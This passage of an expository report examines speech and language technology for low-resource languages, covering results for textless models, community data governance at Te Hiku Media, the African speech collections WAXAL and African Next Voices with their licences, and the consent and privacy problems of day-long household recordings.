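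The team measured translations into Hokkien with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences it shares with a reference version. A model trained on 35 hours of translated speech to go straight from English speech to Hokkien sound units scored 0.1. The team then used software to translate English transcripts into Mandarin and from Mandarin into Hokkien units. Adding 1,500 hours of such speech raised the score to 6.0. When the model also had to predict the Mandarin text before producing Hokkien, it scored 7.3. These scores are low, even considering that real Hokkien speech, converted to units and back, scored only 53 because of measurement errors. The finished system can speak Hokkien without writing it, but every version that worked at all was trained using Mandarin text.

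Zarma would be harder than Hokkien, which had thousands of hours of subtitled drama and a closely related language with an enormous written literature. In Niger, the obvious written intermediary is French, which is unrelated to Zarma. An intermediary can also erase distinctions. Suppose farmers used one verb for sowing and another for sowing again after the first seed died, and the French subtitles used *semer* for both. A system trained on those subtitles would be unlikely to learn the difference, which is what the farmer is asking about.

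Software can also compare recordings directly. Chen and colleagues used encoders to turn each spoken sentence into a single vector, then paired Hokkien sentences with English ones whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This produced 197 hours of matching speech from television dramas and audiobooks. However, the encoders had learned which sentences mean the same thing from written Mandarin and English.

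Software can search recordings in one language without using text, because it only has to match sounds. A user says a word, the encoder turns it into a sequence of vectors, and the program looks through an archive for similar sequences, allowing for faster or slower speech. The Ugandan keyword spotter that learned from 18 recorded words worked similarly. In the farmer's village, where few people write Zarma, an older woman could say the opening words of a proverb and listen to recordings of other people using it. The search will miss synonyms, and short words will produce many false matches. But it needs no transcripts, and the people listening decide what the proverb means. For a community that wants to use its own recordings, this may be more useful than a weak language model.

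### Customs and moral judgements

The experiments described so far cannot show whether training on speech changes a model's cultural knowledge or moral judgements. They test words, grammar, story endings, speech sounds, transcription and translation. The closest to a test of knowledge is a set of 282 spoken prompts by Sternberg and colleagues, on topics such as colours, months, capital cities, arithmetic and the uses of objects. The researchers chose these prompts because each has one correct answer, and many people learn such answers at school. A model could complete every prompt correctly and still be unable to respond sensibly to a question with no agreed answer, such as whether a widow should get seed before her brother-in-law in a bad year.

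Researchers could run a direct experiment with three copies of the same interleaved model. They would train one on conversations from the farmer's region, another on an equal number of hours of Zarma news, and the third on transcripts of the conversations. They would ask all three the same spoken questions about seed, debts and quarrels, and have people from the region judge the answers without knowing which copy gave which answer. If the copy trained on conversations did better than the one trained on news, the content of the conversations made a difference. If it also did better than the copy trained on transcripts, the model learned something from the sound that was missing from the transcripts.

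Developers regularly change how a text model answers by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. A few thousand hours of local conversation might therefore shift a model's judgements more than their small share of the training data suggests. But researchers would have to train the language model itself. If they froze it, as in the Wolof system, the conversations would mostly improve speech recognition.

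### Calls to voice services as training data

Spoken services for farmers and patients could eventually supply speech on the scale these models need. If 100,000 farmers each talked to a service for five minutes a week, they would produce about 430,000 hours a year, more than twice the collection that Cuervo and Marxer used. The callers would ask about real problems, and many could be people who neither read nor use the internet.

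Such recordings would contain more questions than local answers, however. If a text model replies to the farmer, the most detailed advice in the recording is the model's own, and training the next model on the whole conversation would teach it the manual's contents again in Zarma. Callers also tend to simplify what they say to a machine, so they may ask only for a sowing date and not mention the aunt who lost a harvest. A forum where callers answer one another, such as the one behind the Gram Vaani recordings, would capture much more of how people reason. A service could also ask callers a few weeks later what they decided and how it turned out.

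A voice service's terms determine whether the company keeps the sound of a call, keeps only a transcript or deletes both, and whether it trains models on what it keeps. Keeping only transcripts protects callers' voices but leaves nothing for a textless model, which learns from audio alone. The caller may also not be the person who accepted the terms. A farmer who borrows her nephew's phone, for example, may never have heard the terms he agreed to.

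A spoken notice would be fairer. Before recording, the service could play a message that asks to keep the question and explains how long it would be kept and whether it will be used to train software. The caller should be able to refuse by pressing a key and still get her answer. This matters even more for a patient who calls about a miscarriage or HIV, because she may have nobody else to ask and would probably accept any terms to get a reply.

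## Who controls recordings in Māori, Arnhem Land and African projects

A voice service can ask callers for permission before it keeps their recordings, but one caller cannot consent for everyone who shares the language, and sometimes the stories, in a recording. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, an Aboriginal community in northern Australia and a group of African universities and companies have each had to decide who may use such recordings, and their decisions differ widely.

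### Te Hiku Media's archive

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to the region's five Māori tribes. Since 1990 it has broadcast and kept interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. According to the station's own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, the main purpose was to let people hear the region's spoken Māori, whatever the elders were talking about. New Zealand's governments had suppressed the language for decades, and only about 71,000 people now speak it very well. Most Māori speakers can read and use the internet, unlike the millet farmer in Niger. But the tribes have built a good speech recogniser while keeping control of the recordings behind it, which speakers of few other small languages have managed.

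The station first digitised thousands of hours of tape. In 2017 its staff began transcribing interviews and found the work so slow that they decided to build software for it. They needed labelled speech (recordings paired with the correct text), and in 2018 they launched a competition to gather it, as The Spinoff reported. Lee's article for the chip maker Nvidia, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, says the station explained the purpose to elders before asking them to read phrases aloud. The campaign produced nearly 400 hours. Because the speakers read from a text, nobody had to transcribe them afterwards. At the rates measured for Bambara in Mali, transcribing 400 hours would have taken 12,000 to 14,400 hours of work. A community that can't read its own language can't use this method.

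Leoni, Steven and colleagues report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (2024) that the training data has since grown to about 5,000 hours, some of it English, and that the word error rate has fallen from 27 to 10 per cent. An article reposted by an Indonesian university, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), gives the recogniser's accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. The model has 120 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper.

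Te Hiku measures these error rates on its own test, so they are not directly comparable with anyone else's. It had good reasons for not using FLEURS, the collection of Wikipedia sentences that Meta and others use. For *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues marked the Māori part of FLEURS as they would mark a student's work. They found beginners' grammar, and heavy traffic translated with *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. There seemed to be only four readers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. The sentences mention Māori people four times, always to say that they arrived in New Zealand centuries ago. Te Hiku's test has about ten and a half hours of speech. It includes four speakers born before 1930, younger speakers who learned Māori at school or as adults, and people switching between Māori and English at community meetings.

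### A lower error rate that was not good enough

Controlling the recordings also let Te Hiku decide when a model was ready to use. In one round of work, its engineers wanted to fix a fault: whenever a second person spoke, the recogniser dropped their words until the first speaker returned. They prepared a test from an hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker, then made extra training examples by joining recordings of different people. Meta had classed a second voice in its commissioned recordings as a critical fault, whereas Te Hiku thought a Māori recogniser had to handle one.

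The new model had a lower error rate, but the station's language specialists noticed that it made mistakes with the local accent. In the Far North, people often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though everyone spells it with "wh". The earlier model had transcribed such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The team was prepared to release the model with the second fault, because either word gave a grammatical sentence. It would not release the model with the first, because the tribes who owned the station would have seen their own speech written as nonsense.

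Leoni and colleagues suspected that 930 hours of added English, in which the sound "h" nearly always matches the letter "h", had made the model worse at the regional spelling. They added about 90 hours of Māori recordings from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech, which fixed the fault and lowered the error rate again. A company that judged the model by word error rate alone would have released the faulty version, because its error rate was lower than its predecessor's. Preventing that requires someone who knows the dialect and has the authority to delay a release.

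### Guardianship and the CARE principles

Te Hiku calls itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings rather than their owner, and has written a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence on that basis. Any benefit from the data has to go back to the people it came from. Te Hiku will not release Māori data openly, and it decides each access request according to Māori custom. It says most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open-source technology, so by publishing everything "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

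The terms are clearest for the station's programming interface, an online service that lets outside software send in speech and get results back. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, explains that anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement. Users may not use the service for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language or mining Māori data. An outside developer can therefore offer Māori speech recognition without holding the recordings. Te Hiku has also turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. The terms are still developing, and Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, has proposed five further licences based on them.

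The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published a general version of these ideas in 2019 as the CARE principles:

- **Collective benefit:** the community gains from the use of its data, as well as the researchers or the company.
- **Authority to control:** the community decides who may use the data and for what.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data have to show how their work supports the community, for example by training its members.
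- **Ethics:** they weigh harms and benefits as the community sees them, including those of later uses that nobody has planned yet.

The alliance meant CARE to accompany FAIR, an older set of principles for making data findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data) and reusable. A speech collection can meet every FAIR requirement even if nobody asked the speakers' community whether it wanted one.

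CARE does not specify who speaks for a community. In the Far North this is fairly clear, because five tribes own the station and elders approved its move into digital technology at a meeting in 2013. Kukutai lists other conditions that favour Māori: an 1840 treaty that upholds their authority over their treasures, tribes with economic and political weight, and a digitally advanced state. Zarma speakers have no comparable body. If a ministry, a university or a council of elders became the guardian, the farmer might have no more influence over it than over a foreign company. Collective consent can protect her from outsiders, but she would still need her own right to refuse.

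### Māori in OpenAI's Whisper

Te Hiku's refusal did not keep Māori out of general systems. OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and the company's paper lists 1,381 of those hours as Māori. The real figure may be lower, because some of that audio could be mislabelled. In the same paper, OpenAI's researchers found that most of the supposed Welsh in their translation data was English that software had labelled wrongly.

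Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) wrote *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language project. They acknowledged that a single model that could transcribe many languages was ground-breaking. But they objected that nobody had explained where the Indigenous recordings came from, who had given access to them, or who had granted the right to build something from them and give it away (quoted in Willison, 2023).

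Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, so it could quote only a general statement from the company's website about working with industry leaders and policymakers. On Hugging Face, which hosts copies of Whisper, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* asking Māori how their data could be used and retraining the models without it. A developer, Sanchit Gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could retrain them, because only OpenAI had the training data. He suggested a setting that stops Whisper from choosing Māori as the language of a transcript. This would hide what the model had learned without removing it, and anyone running their own copy could switch Māori back on. Mahelona then joined the discussion and said his side wanted to know what the data was and how OpenAI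 had obtained it, but did not want the data itself.

That is a modest request, and OpenAI could meet at least part of it by publishing a list of sources. Te Hiku cannot use its licence to compel this, because the licence binds only people who have agreed to it. Kukutai points out that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, and Context describes the use of scraped material for AI as a legal grey area. Keeping an archive closed protects its contents but not Māori speech that is already on public websites.

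### Oral and institutional languages in Arnhem Land

Te Hiku wanted a speech recogniser but objected to other people building one without permission. In northern Australia, the linguist Steven Bird came to doubt whether a recogniser was the right thing to build. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024) describes five years that Bird and Dean Yibarbuk, a senior landowner in Arnhem Land, spent working together in a remote Aboriginal community. Bird had spent much of his career on methods for recording and transcribing small languages, and he writes that the collaboration unsettled his Western view of language as data for machines to exploit.

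He had written in an earlier paper, *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), that Indigenous people often react badly to the idea that their languages are data ready for the taking. When technologists treat local knowledge as a commodity, they bypass the people with the authority to pass it on, and that loss of authority is one reason languages decline. In many Aboriginal communities, kinship and ties to a place determine who may tell a story and to whom, but a sound file carries none of those limits. Speakers also usually have to spend weeks writing down a language that they use face to face, so that a machine can produce text that few of them want to read.

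By comparison, Bird and Yibarbuk built only simple prototypes to support their own work together, and from that experience they developed a pattern for designing tools around local interests. In a related project, described in *Fashioning Local Designs from Generic Speech Technologies in an Australian Aboriginal Community* (2022), Éric Le Ferrand, Bird and Laurent Besacier trained software to find spoken words in recordings and used it in an activity with Aboriginal participants. Their software resembles the proverb search described in the previous section.

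This rests on a distinction between institutional and oral languages. People use institutional languages in schools, courts, offices and the media, usually with a standard spelling. They use oral languages mainly with people they know, to talk about a life they share. In *Must NLP Be Extractive?*, Bird counts about 500 institutional languages and 6,500 oral ones. Dictation and machine translation suit institutional languages, because strangers use them and need to exchange information accurately. For oral languages, he proposes "relational" technology, which helps people deal with one another. For example, instead of translating between a nurse and her patients, software might help her learn enough of their language to greet them and ask where it hurts.

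### Is such work extractive?

Bird argues that most language technology resembles mining because researchers take recordings from a community, turn them into models and publications elsewhere, and keep most of the benefit.

Keren and colleagues reply that neglect is harmful too. Relational work is also slow. At five years per community, the same few researchers would reach only a tiny fraction of 6,500 languages. Bird could answer that reaching them all is an outsider's ambition, and that most of those communities have not asked for it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address what should happen when a community does ask and no researcher has five years to spare.

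The history of Māori also complicates the distinction. Leoni and colleagues describe Māori as a language with deep oral roots, first written down in the early 1800s. It now has schools, broadcasters and a transcription service because its speakers fought for them. If engineers in 1970 had offered speech recognisers only to languages with strong institutions, they might well have left Māori out. Zarma is also difficult to place, since radio stations broadcast in it to large audiences but few people write it.

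Duncan and colleagues nevertheless cite Bird and agree with much of what he says. They complain of a "saviour" complex among technologists who want to be first to cover every language, and then describe the recogniser they built themselves. Together, the two positions suggest that whether speech recognition is extractive depends on whether the speakers can choose the goal and stop the work. Te Hiku's tribes can do both.

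### WAXAL and African Next Voices

WAXAL, a collection of speech from sub-Saharan Africa, takes nearly the opposite approach to Te Hiku's. Google paid for it, and African universities and companies collected it between 2021 and 2024. The first version, released in February 2026, covered 21 languages, with about 1,250 transcribed hours out of more than 11,000. It now covers 27 languages, with 2,340 transcribed hours out of 14,100, according to the revised paper, *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). Press reports give a figure of 7,000 volunteers but differ on where the project found them. Diack and colleagues count 5,021 speakers in the transcribed part and name the collecting organisations, which include Makerere University, the University of Ghana and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company.

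Most of the speakers were recorded in their own surroundings, describing pictures as in Project Vaani. Where a language had no writing system of its own, transcribers spelled it in the English alphabet, a more permissive rule than Meta's. Other people read scripts in a studio so that developers could build synthetic voices.

African Next Voices is a similar effort, with funding from the Gates Foundation, led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. It has recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages and, according to Keren and colleagues, eventually aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to 20. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presents the South African part.

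Diack and colleagues call WAXAL's arrangement a "community-owned partnership model", but in both projects the recordings belong to the partner universities and companies, not to the speakers or any body that represents them. Ownership also gives the partners limited control, because WAXAL's Creative Commons licence, like Vaani's, allows commercial use, and an owner cannot withdraw that permission from people who keep to the terms. Makerere could publish its next collection on stricter terms, but it has little power left over this one.

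Diack and colleagues state that participants agreed to the release of their speech "for research purposes under a permissive license", but the licence does not limit use to research. A company could use the recordings to train a telephone sales system. A speaker might not mind, but agreeing to research is different from agreeing to that. For the studio voices, Diack and colleagues judge that the benefits outweigh the risk of unforeseen uses. Under CARE, the speakers' communities would make that judgement.

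The benefits are real, however. Diack and colleagues further trained three existing models on each of 19 languages and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The table gives word error rates, which can exceed 100 per cent because words the model adds count as errors.

| Model | Average, before and after | Luganda, before and after | Ikposo, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
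| Google's Gemma 3n | 98% → 43% | 90% → 27% | 104% → 81% |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 122% → 51% | 108% → 24% | 109% → 78% |
| Meta's MMS | 51% → 42% | 35% → 19% | not available → 76% |

The gains also carried over to a separate collection of Ugandan recordings, on which Gemma's error rate for Luganda fell from 93 to 30 per cent. Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, had more than twice as many transcribed hours as Luganda, but its results were still too poor to use, so more data of the same kind may not be enough for Ikposo.

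Groups outside the project can get such gains for themselves. *WaxalNet* reports another set of speech recognisers for 19 African languages, built with computing from two small organisations, LyngualLabs and Open Token, and help from native speakers at Carnegie Mellon University's African campus. The team did not have to negotiate with anyone first. Much less recorded speech was available before the recent projects. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a paper on a new Kenyan collection, describes an earlier one with a total of 177 hours for Swahili, Dholuo and Luhya.

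### Licences that ask outsiders to give something back

Some African researchers have looked for terms between Te Hiku's and Google's. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria and Strathmore University in Kenya developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose name is Igbo for raising up a community. Broadly, users in Africa and other developing countries get terms much like an ordinary open licence, while users in rich countries must share some benefit in return, whether money or something else. Chijioke Okorie, who led the work on the licence, also co-wrote *Swivuriso*, so the people behind African Next Voices know the alternatives to an open licence.

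The Esethu licence, which the South African company Lelapa AI developed with other researchers for a small set of read isiXhosa recordings, goes further by charging companies from outside Africa a fee, which is meant to fund the collection of more speech. African organisations can use the recordings without paying.

Both licences respond to a weakness of open data that Te Hiku identified, which is that the same free file is worth far more to a company with thousands of processors than to a start-up in Kumasi. Charging only the company would let the start-up keep using the data for free and bring in some income. But a foreign company might qualify for the free terms through a local subsidiary. It might also ignore the terms without the owners finding out, because ten hours of recordings leave little visible trace in a model trained on millions. Some countries let developers copy protected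 works to train software without a licence. And if a language has little commercial value, a company may decide not to use the recordings rather than pay for them, so the speakers would receive neither money nor a better speech recogniser.

### What refusing costs, and what sharing costs

OpenAI included Māori in Whisper using whatever data it found, despite Te Hiku's refusal to share its recordings. This is a counterexample to the usual objection to refusal, that a language disappears from general systems if its best recordings stay closed. The refusal may still have made general systems worse at Māori, which matters to people who use Whisper on their phones and have never heard of Te Hiku. They do have an alternative, which works well by Te Hiku's own measurements.

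That alternative cost a great deal to create. New Zealand's government pays for Papa Reo, a seven-year project that is also meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build tools while keeping their data, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Even in New Zealand, resources can be precarious. The researcher Te Taka Keegan has kept a synthetic Māori voice from public release while he discusses its guardianship with the speaker's three tribes, and the model runs on hosting and computing power that a company donated for one year. A community in Niger that refused to share its recordings would probably have no speech recogniser of its own and no ministry to pay for one, so its members could wait many years for a phone that recognises their speech.

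Sharing does the most harm when recordings contain secrets, or when someone could use a recognisable voice against its owner. That harm cannot be undone, whereas a community that refuses this year can still agree next year, which is a good reason to start with restricted access when people are undecided. Te Hiku's programming interface shows that restricted access can still allow some use, although an online service is of little help to someone without a connection. A downloadable model would work offline, but people could also copy it and ignore the terms.

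A community can set different rules for different recordings. When the millet farmer describes a photograph of a market, the recording helps software to recognise Zarma and reveals little that her neighbours would want to guard. They could reasonably publish it, without her postcode, if she agreed. Her account of how her aunt lost a harvest, or an elder's account of which family has rights to which land, would teach a model more about how the community thinks, but the community often has more reason to withhold such recordings. Te Hiku already makes such distinctions, and can keep restricted knowledge and share it only with the people entitled to it. Tribe members, 84 per cent of whom live outside the Far North, can listen to the elders in the rest of its archive online.

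## Day-long audio recordings of family life in villages

Child-language researchers have recorded talk that pictures and prompts rarely draw out. They put a small recorder on a young child in the morning, leave, and return for it in the evening. The recording includes meals, errands, quarrels and visits that nobody staged. If the millet farmer's two-year-old wore one, it could record a neighbour contradicting the older woman's advice about sowing, as well as things the neighbour never meant strangers to hear.

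### A recorder in a child's vest

*Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020) describes recordings of 55 children under four in a farming community in the highlands of southern Mexico. Children who could walk wore a vest with an audio recorder and a miniature camera that took a photograph every 30 seconds. For babies, a caregiver wore the camera. The researchers stayed away for the 9 to 11 hours of recording.

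Tseltal babies spend much of the day tied to their mother's back, so the recorder they wear goes with her as she cooks and visits relatives, although she may leave the baby at home when she works in the fields. Women's voices therefore dominate the recordings. In a 670-hour collection of child-worn recordings from several countries, women speak for 262 hours and men for 12, according to *BabyHuBERT* (Charlot, Kunze and colleagues, 2025). On Luganda radio, by contrast, men spoke alone for nine times as many hours as women did.

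The recordings represent village life better than they represent people who cannot read. All the Tseltal fathers had finished primary school, but 23 per cent of the mothers had not. Many of the parents could probably read, though most of the talk in their homes would never have been written down.

The Tseltal collection has more than 500 hours of audio, of which Casillas and colleagues planned to transcribe about ten. They chose ten children and transcribed an hour from each, mostly clips selected at random plus some of the liveliest moments. Each hour of audio took around 50 hours of work, because people talked over one another and over background noise. An hour of Bambara took 30 to 36.

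### What village children hear

In the random clips, people spoke to the Tseltal children for only 3.6 minutes an hour, about a third of the North American figure. The children still babbled, said their first words and combined words at roughly the usual ages, although studies of mostly Western families had found that children's vocabulary grows faster when people speak to them more. The study had only one recording from each of ten children, so it could have missed smaller differences, for example in vocabulary. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports that Tseltal babies also learn the meanings of words, which milestones in speaking cannot show.

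The same three researchers then studied Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea, where adults chat with babies face to face. Tseltal adults expect babies to watch what goes on around them, so the team expected Rossel children to hear much more speech addressed to them. They recorded 57 children for 7 to 9 hours each and analysed ten. People spoke to those ten for 3.1 minutes an hour, slightly less than in the Tseltal village, and they too reached the milestones on time. The difference in attitudes appeared in who spoke to the children, since men and other children did more of the talking on Rossel. The researchers think how much people talk to children depends mainly on daily life, because adults with gardens to tend and many relatives nearby talk mostly to each other.

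In each hour, Tseltal children were within earshot of 21 minutes of talk meant for someone else, and Rossel children of 36 minutes. This overheard talk is the valuable part for teaching a model how a community reasons, because nobody produced it for a microphone and it includes replies. However, the studies measured how long people talked and to whom, and did not analyse what they said about matters such as seed or debts.

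### Where the findings disagree

Researchers disagree about who teaches children to talk. An earlier study of Yucatec Mayan children, based on one-hour videos, found that speech addressed to them rose steeply between ages one and three, mostly because other children talked to them more. Casillas and colleagues found no such rise among Tseltal children, who heard 81 per cent of the speech addressed to them from adults. They suggest that the results differ because the Tseltal children had few older siblings, and because more adults may be around over a whole day than during a short filming session. Bunce and Casillas, in *Cross linguistic examination of young childrens everyday language experiences*, also found that the amount of speech addressed to children stayed stable with age among 69 children in five settings, including these two villages. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* argues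 that other children's speech is important, using day-long recordings of 12 children in two Shipibo-Konibo villages in the Peruvian Amazon. Children there often play in large groups with little adult supervision.

Estimates of how much speech children hear depend on how researchers measure it. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2017) used observers instead of recorders to study the Tsimane', who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, they estimated that people spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking one-on-one to children under four. Casillas and colleagues cite a recording-based estimate of up to 4.8 minutes. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues analysed recordings of 24 Tsimane' children in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*. Their estimate of everything a child hears roughly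 quadrupled when they included overlapping, background and non-linguistic sounds. A statement that village children hear "little speech" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which speech it counts.

The largest study seems at first to contradict the village studies. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 40,000 hours of audio from 12 countries, including Tsimane', Rossel and Senegalese recordings. It used LENA, a commercial recorder with software that counts adults' utterances and children's speech-like sounds. For every 100 additional adult utterances an hour, children made 27 more speech-like sounds. The mother's education, the child's gender and whether the child heard more than one language made no significant difference.

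The two results are compatible. Bergelson and colleagues counted all clear adult speech near the child, including adults' talk to each other, and measured how much children vocalised rather than when they reached a milestone. A talkative child may also draw more talk from adults. The finding on education is more surprising, because earlier studies had linked education to language skills. The study's *Supplemental Information* (2023) supports the count of children's sounds by showing that it correlates at 0.7 with vocabulary. Those children were American, so it is uncertain how well the count reflects a Tsimane' child's vocabulary.

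Some researchers who contributed recordings worried that comparing minority communities could misrepresent or harm them. Bergelson and colleagues therefore numbered the collections in their charts instead of naming them, so readers of the main results cannot see whether the pattern holds in each village.

### Teaching software to follow a household

About 80 per cent of a typical day-long recording contains no speech. The rest is full of short utterances, muffled voices and people talking at once. Software must first identify who is speaking and when. Researchers usually use it to distinguish between the child wearing the recorder, other children, women and men.

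LENA's developers trained it on American families, but it does not consistently fail elsewhere. *Supplemental Information* reports correlations between LENA's counts and human counts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For adult speech, the correlation was 0.77 on Rossel, 0.74 for Tsimane' and 0.48 for Wolof in Senegal. For children's sounds, it was 0.67, 0.77 and 0.71. One collection from English-speaking American homes scored lower than all three on both measures, with 0.40 for adult speech and 0.51 for children's sounds. Differences in how people annotated the recordings explain some of the variation, including the low Wolof figure.

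Charlot and colleagues built a model for day-long recordings. They gathered 39,029 hours in more than 40 languages and used older software to find the speech. They joined stretches of speech separated by less than two seconds of silence, up to a limit of 30 seconds. This left 13,164 hours, on which they pre-trained an encoder with self-supervised learning. They then used recordings that people had labelled to teach it to recognise the four kinds of speaker.

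English makes up 57 per cent of the training audio. Another 40 per cent comes from Timor-Leste, the Solomon Islands, Papua New Guinea, Bolivia, Mexico and Nepal, including 201 hours of Tseltal, 363 of Tsimane' and 570 from Rossel. Meta's inspectors would have rejected much of this audio because it contains background noise and more than one voice, but Charlot and colleagues needed recordings with both.

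They tested the model on 20 hours from English-speaking homes, using the same F1 measure, from 0 to 100, as the Vaani team:

| Who labelled the speech | Average F1 | F1 for other children |
|---|---|---|
| LENA | 40.8 | 28.5 |
| Software based on OpenAI's Whisper | 53.6 | 20.6 |
| BabyHuBERT | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| A second person | 69.8 | 60.4 |

Even people disagree about who is speaking in such audio, so the second person's score is low and BabyHuBERT's is close to the best that can be expected. On six collections in various languages, its scores ranged from 55.0 to 76.1. It did best in Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, where it beat a version of the encoder trained on English audiobooks by 14.0 and 18.3 points. Its English score was in the middle, even though English made up more than half of the training audio.

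These results show that software can handle crowded, noisy village recordings if it is trained on similar ones. But BabyHuBERT's abilities are still narrow, since it can tell a mother from a cousin without recognising what either of them said. Because of the 30-second limit, a language model trained on the same clips could not connect a neighbour's objection with advice given ten minutes earlier. Few people have tried training encoders on day-long recordings. *BabAR* (2026), a paper on recognising young children's speech sounds, lists only one other, and it was trained on recordings of American families.

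### Visitors who never agreed

In the Tseltal village, the researchers explained the study in Tseltal to the household members who were present and obtained their consent orally instead of on paper, according to *English-Speaking Adults' Labeling of Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Across Languages*. But this covers only the people at home that morning. An aunt who visits in the afternoon may not know that the vest contains a microphone. On Rossel, up to 19 other people spoke within earshot in one clip of two and a half minutes. Adults there also pass babies around, sometimes as far as several villages away, so a baby could carry a recorder into homes that no researcher has visited.

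An American study that records adults all day has a partial answer. *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data* explains that in Utah, the law requires only one party to a conversation to consent. The researchers nevertheless thought that other people should know about the recording and be able to avoid it, so participants wear a badge announcing it. Where some people cannot read a badge, a village could instead hold a meeting and agree on a bright vest that everyone recognises. People would then know when a recorder was running, but to refuse they would have to stay away from the child, which is difficult when the child lives next door and belongs to their family. (Cameras worn at work cause the same difficulty for colleagues.)

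Families are also unlikely to foresee what software can extract from the recordings. They can imagine a person listening more easily than a program that counts how often each father shouts or finds one woman's voice in every house she visited. The Tseltal families consented in 2015, and ten years later their recordings helped to train BabyHuBERT, using a method that had not been invented when they agreed. No researcher could have described that use to them in 2015, so researchers would have had to go back and ask for consent again.

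### Neighbours, deletion and locked archives

Neighbours are the people most likely to recognise a recorded voice. Casillas transcribed the Tseltal clips with a native speaker who knew every recorded family, and three islanders helped on Rossel. Local knowledge makes the transcripts more accurate, because a neighbour can identify a muffled voice from across the yard, but she also hears what people said when she was out of the room. A stranger would threaten privacy less but make more mistakes. Transcribing only about an hour per child limits the exposure, but a project that transcribes everything loses that protection.

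A right to delete recordings is also hard to use. A mother can ask the researchers to erase the hour when she quarrelled with her brother, but only if she remembers when it was. She would have to listen for ten hours to check the whole day. A visiting aunt would first need to find out that a recording exists. Software could search for her voice, but it would need a sample of it and permission to search everyone else's recordings, and the same search could be used to spy on her.

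Because consent and deletion are so incomplete, researchers rely heavily on restricting access. The Tseltal and Rossel recordings are in HomeBank, an online archive of family recordings. Casillas, or Bergelson in her absence, approves each project for a fixed period and can revoke access if someone misuses the files or stores or shares them improperly. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* released only tables of counts, because its consent process did not allow sharing the raw audio. These rules protect speakers far better than the open licences of Vaani and WAXAL. But a researcher at a foreign university controls access to the HomeBank recordings, whereas five Māori tribes own Te Hiku Media.

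Charlot and colleagues extended the restrictions to their model. After an independent ethics assessment, they released it under a licence that forbids commercial use and surveillance, requires users to report misuse and applies the same terms to any model built from it. This is a sensible way to share results without sharing the audio, although the terms can be enforced only if someone notices a violation.

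### The same safeguards at a larger scale

Omnilingual ASR's encoder was trained on 4.3 million hours of audio. Charlot and colleagues kept about a third of their raw recordings. At that rate, collecting 4.3 million usable hours would require nearly 13 million hours of recording, or about 1.3 million ten-hour days. A field worker who explained the project properly to two households a day, 250 days a year, would need about 2,500 years for the visits alone. Nobody could check that much audio for secrets either. *Supplemental Information* estimates that transcribing the 40,000 hours from the 1,001 children would occupy about 500 people for a year.

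A company working at that scale would probably replace the conversation with a recorded notice and the archivist with standard terms. Revoking access would achieve little once a model had been trained on the recordings.

A smaller project could keep the safeguards. The Wolof encoder improved after training on 860 hours of audio. To end up with that much at the same rate of loss, a team would need about 2,600 hours of day-long recordings, or 260 recorded days, and one field worker could make those visits in about six months. The Solomon Islands collection is already twice that size. Noisy household audio might help less than the cleaner Wolof clips did, but a village or group of villages could test this with recordings it controls.

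Such a model would probably remain outside commercial systems, because terms like BabyHuBERT's would bar companies from building it into a product. A company that wanted day-long recordings would have to collect its own. Even if it paid families well and obtained their agreement, it could still record visitors who had not agreed, such as an aunt who stopped by in the afternoon.

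## Images and video from the public web

Companies that build general image and video models seldom need to visit families, because billions of photographs and videos are already public. The millet farmer in Niger may well appear in a few of them, such as a tourist's clip, an aid agency's appeal or her nephew's film of a wedding. What a model can learn about her depends on how many of these exist, who made them and how they were captioned.

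### Dialling random videos

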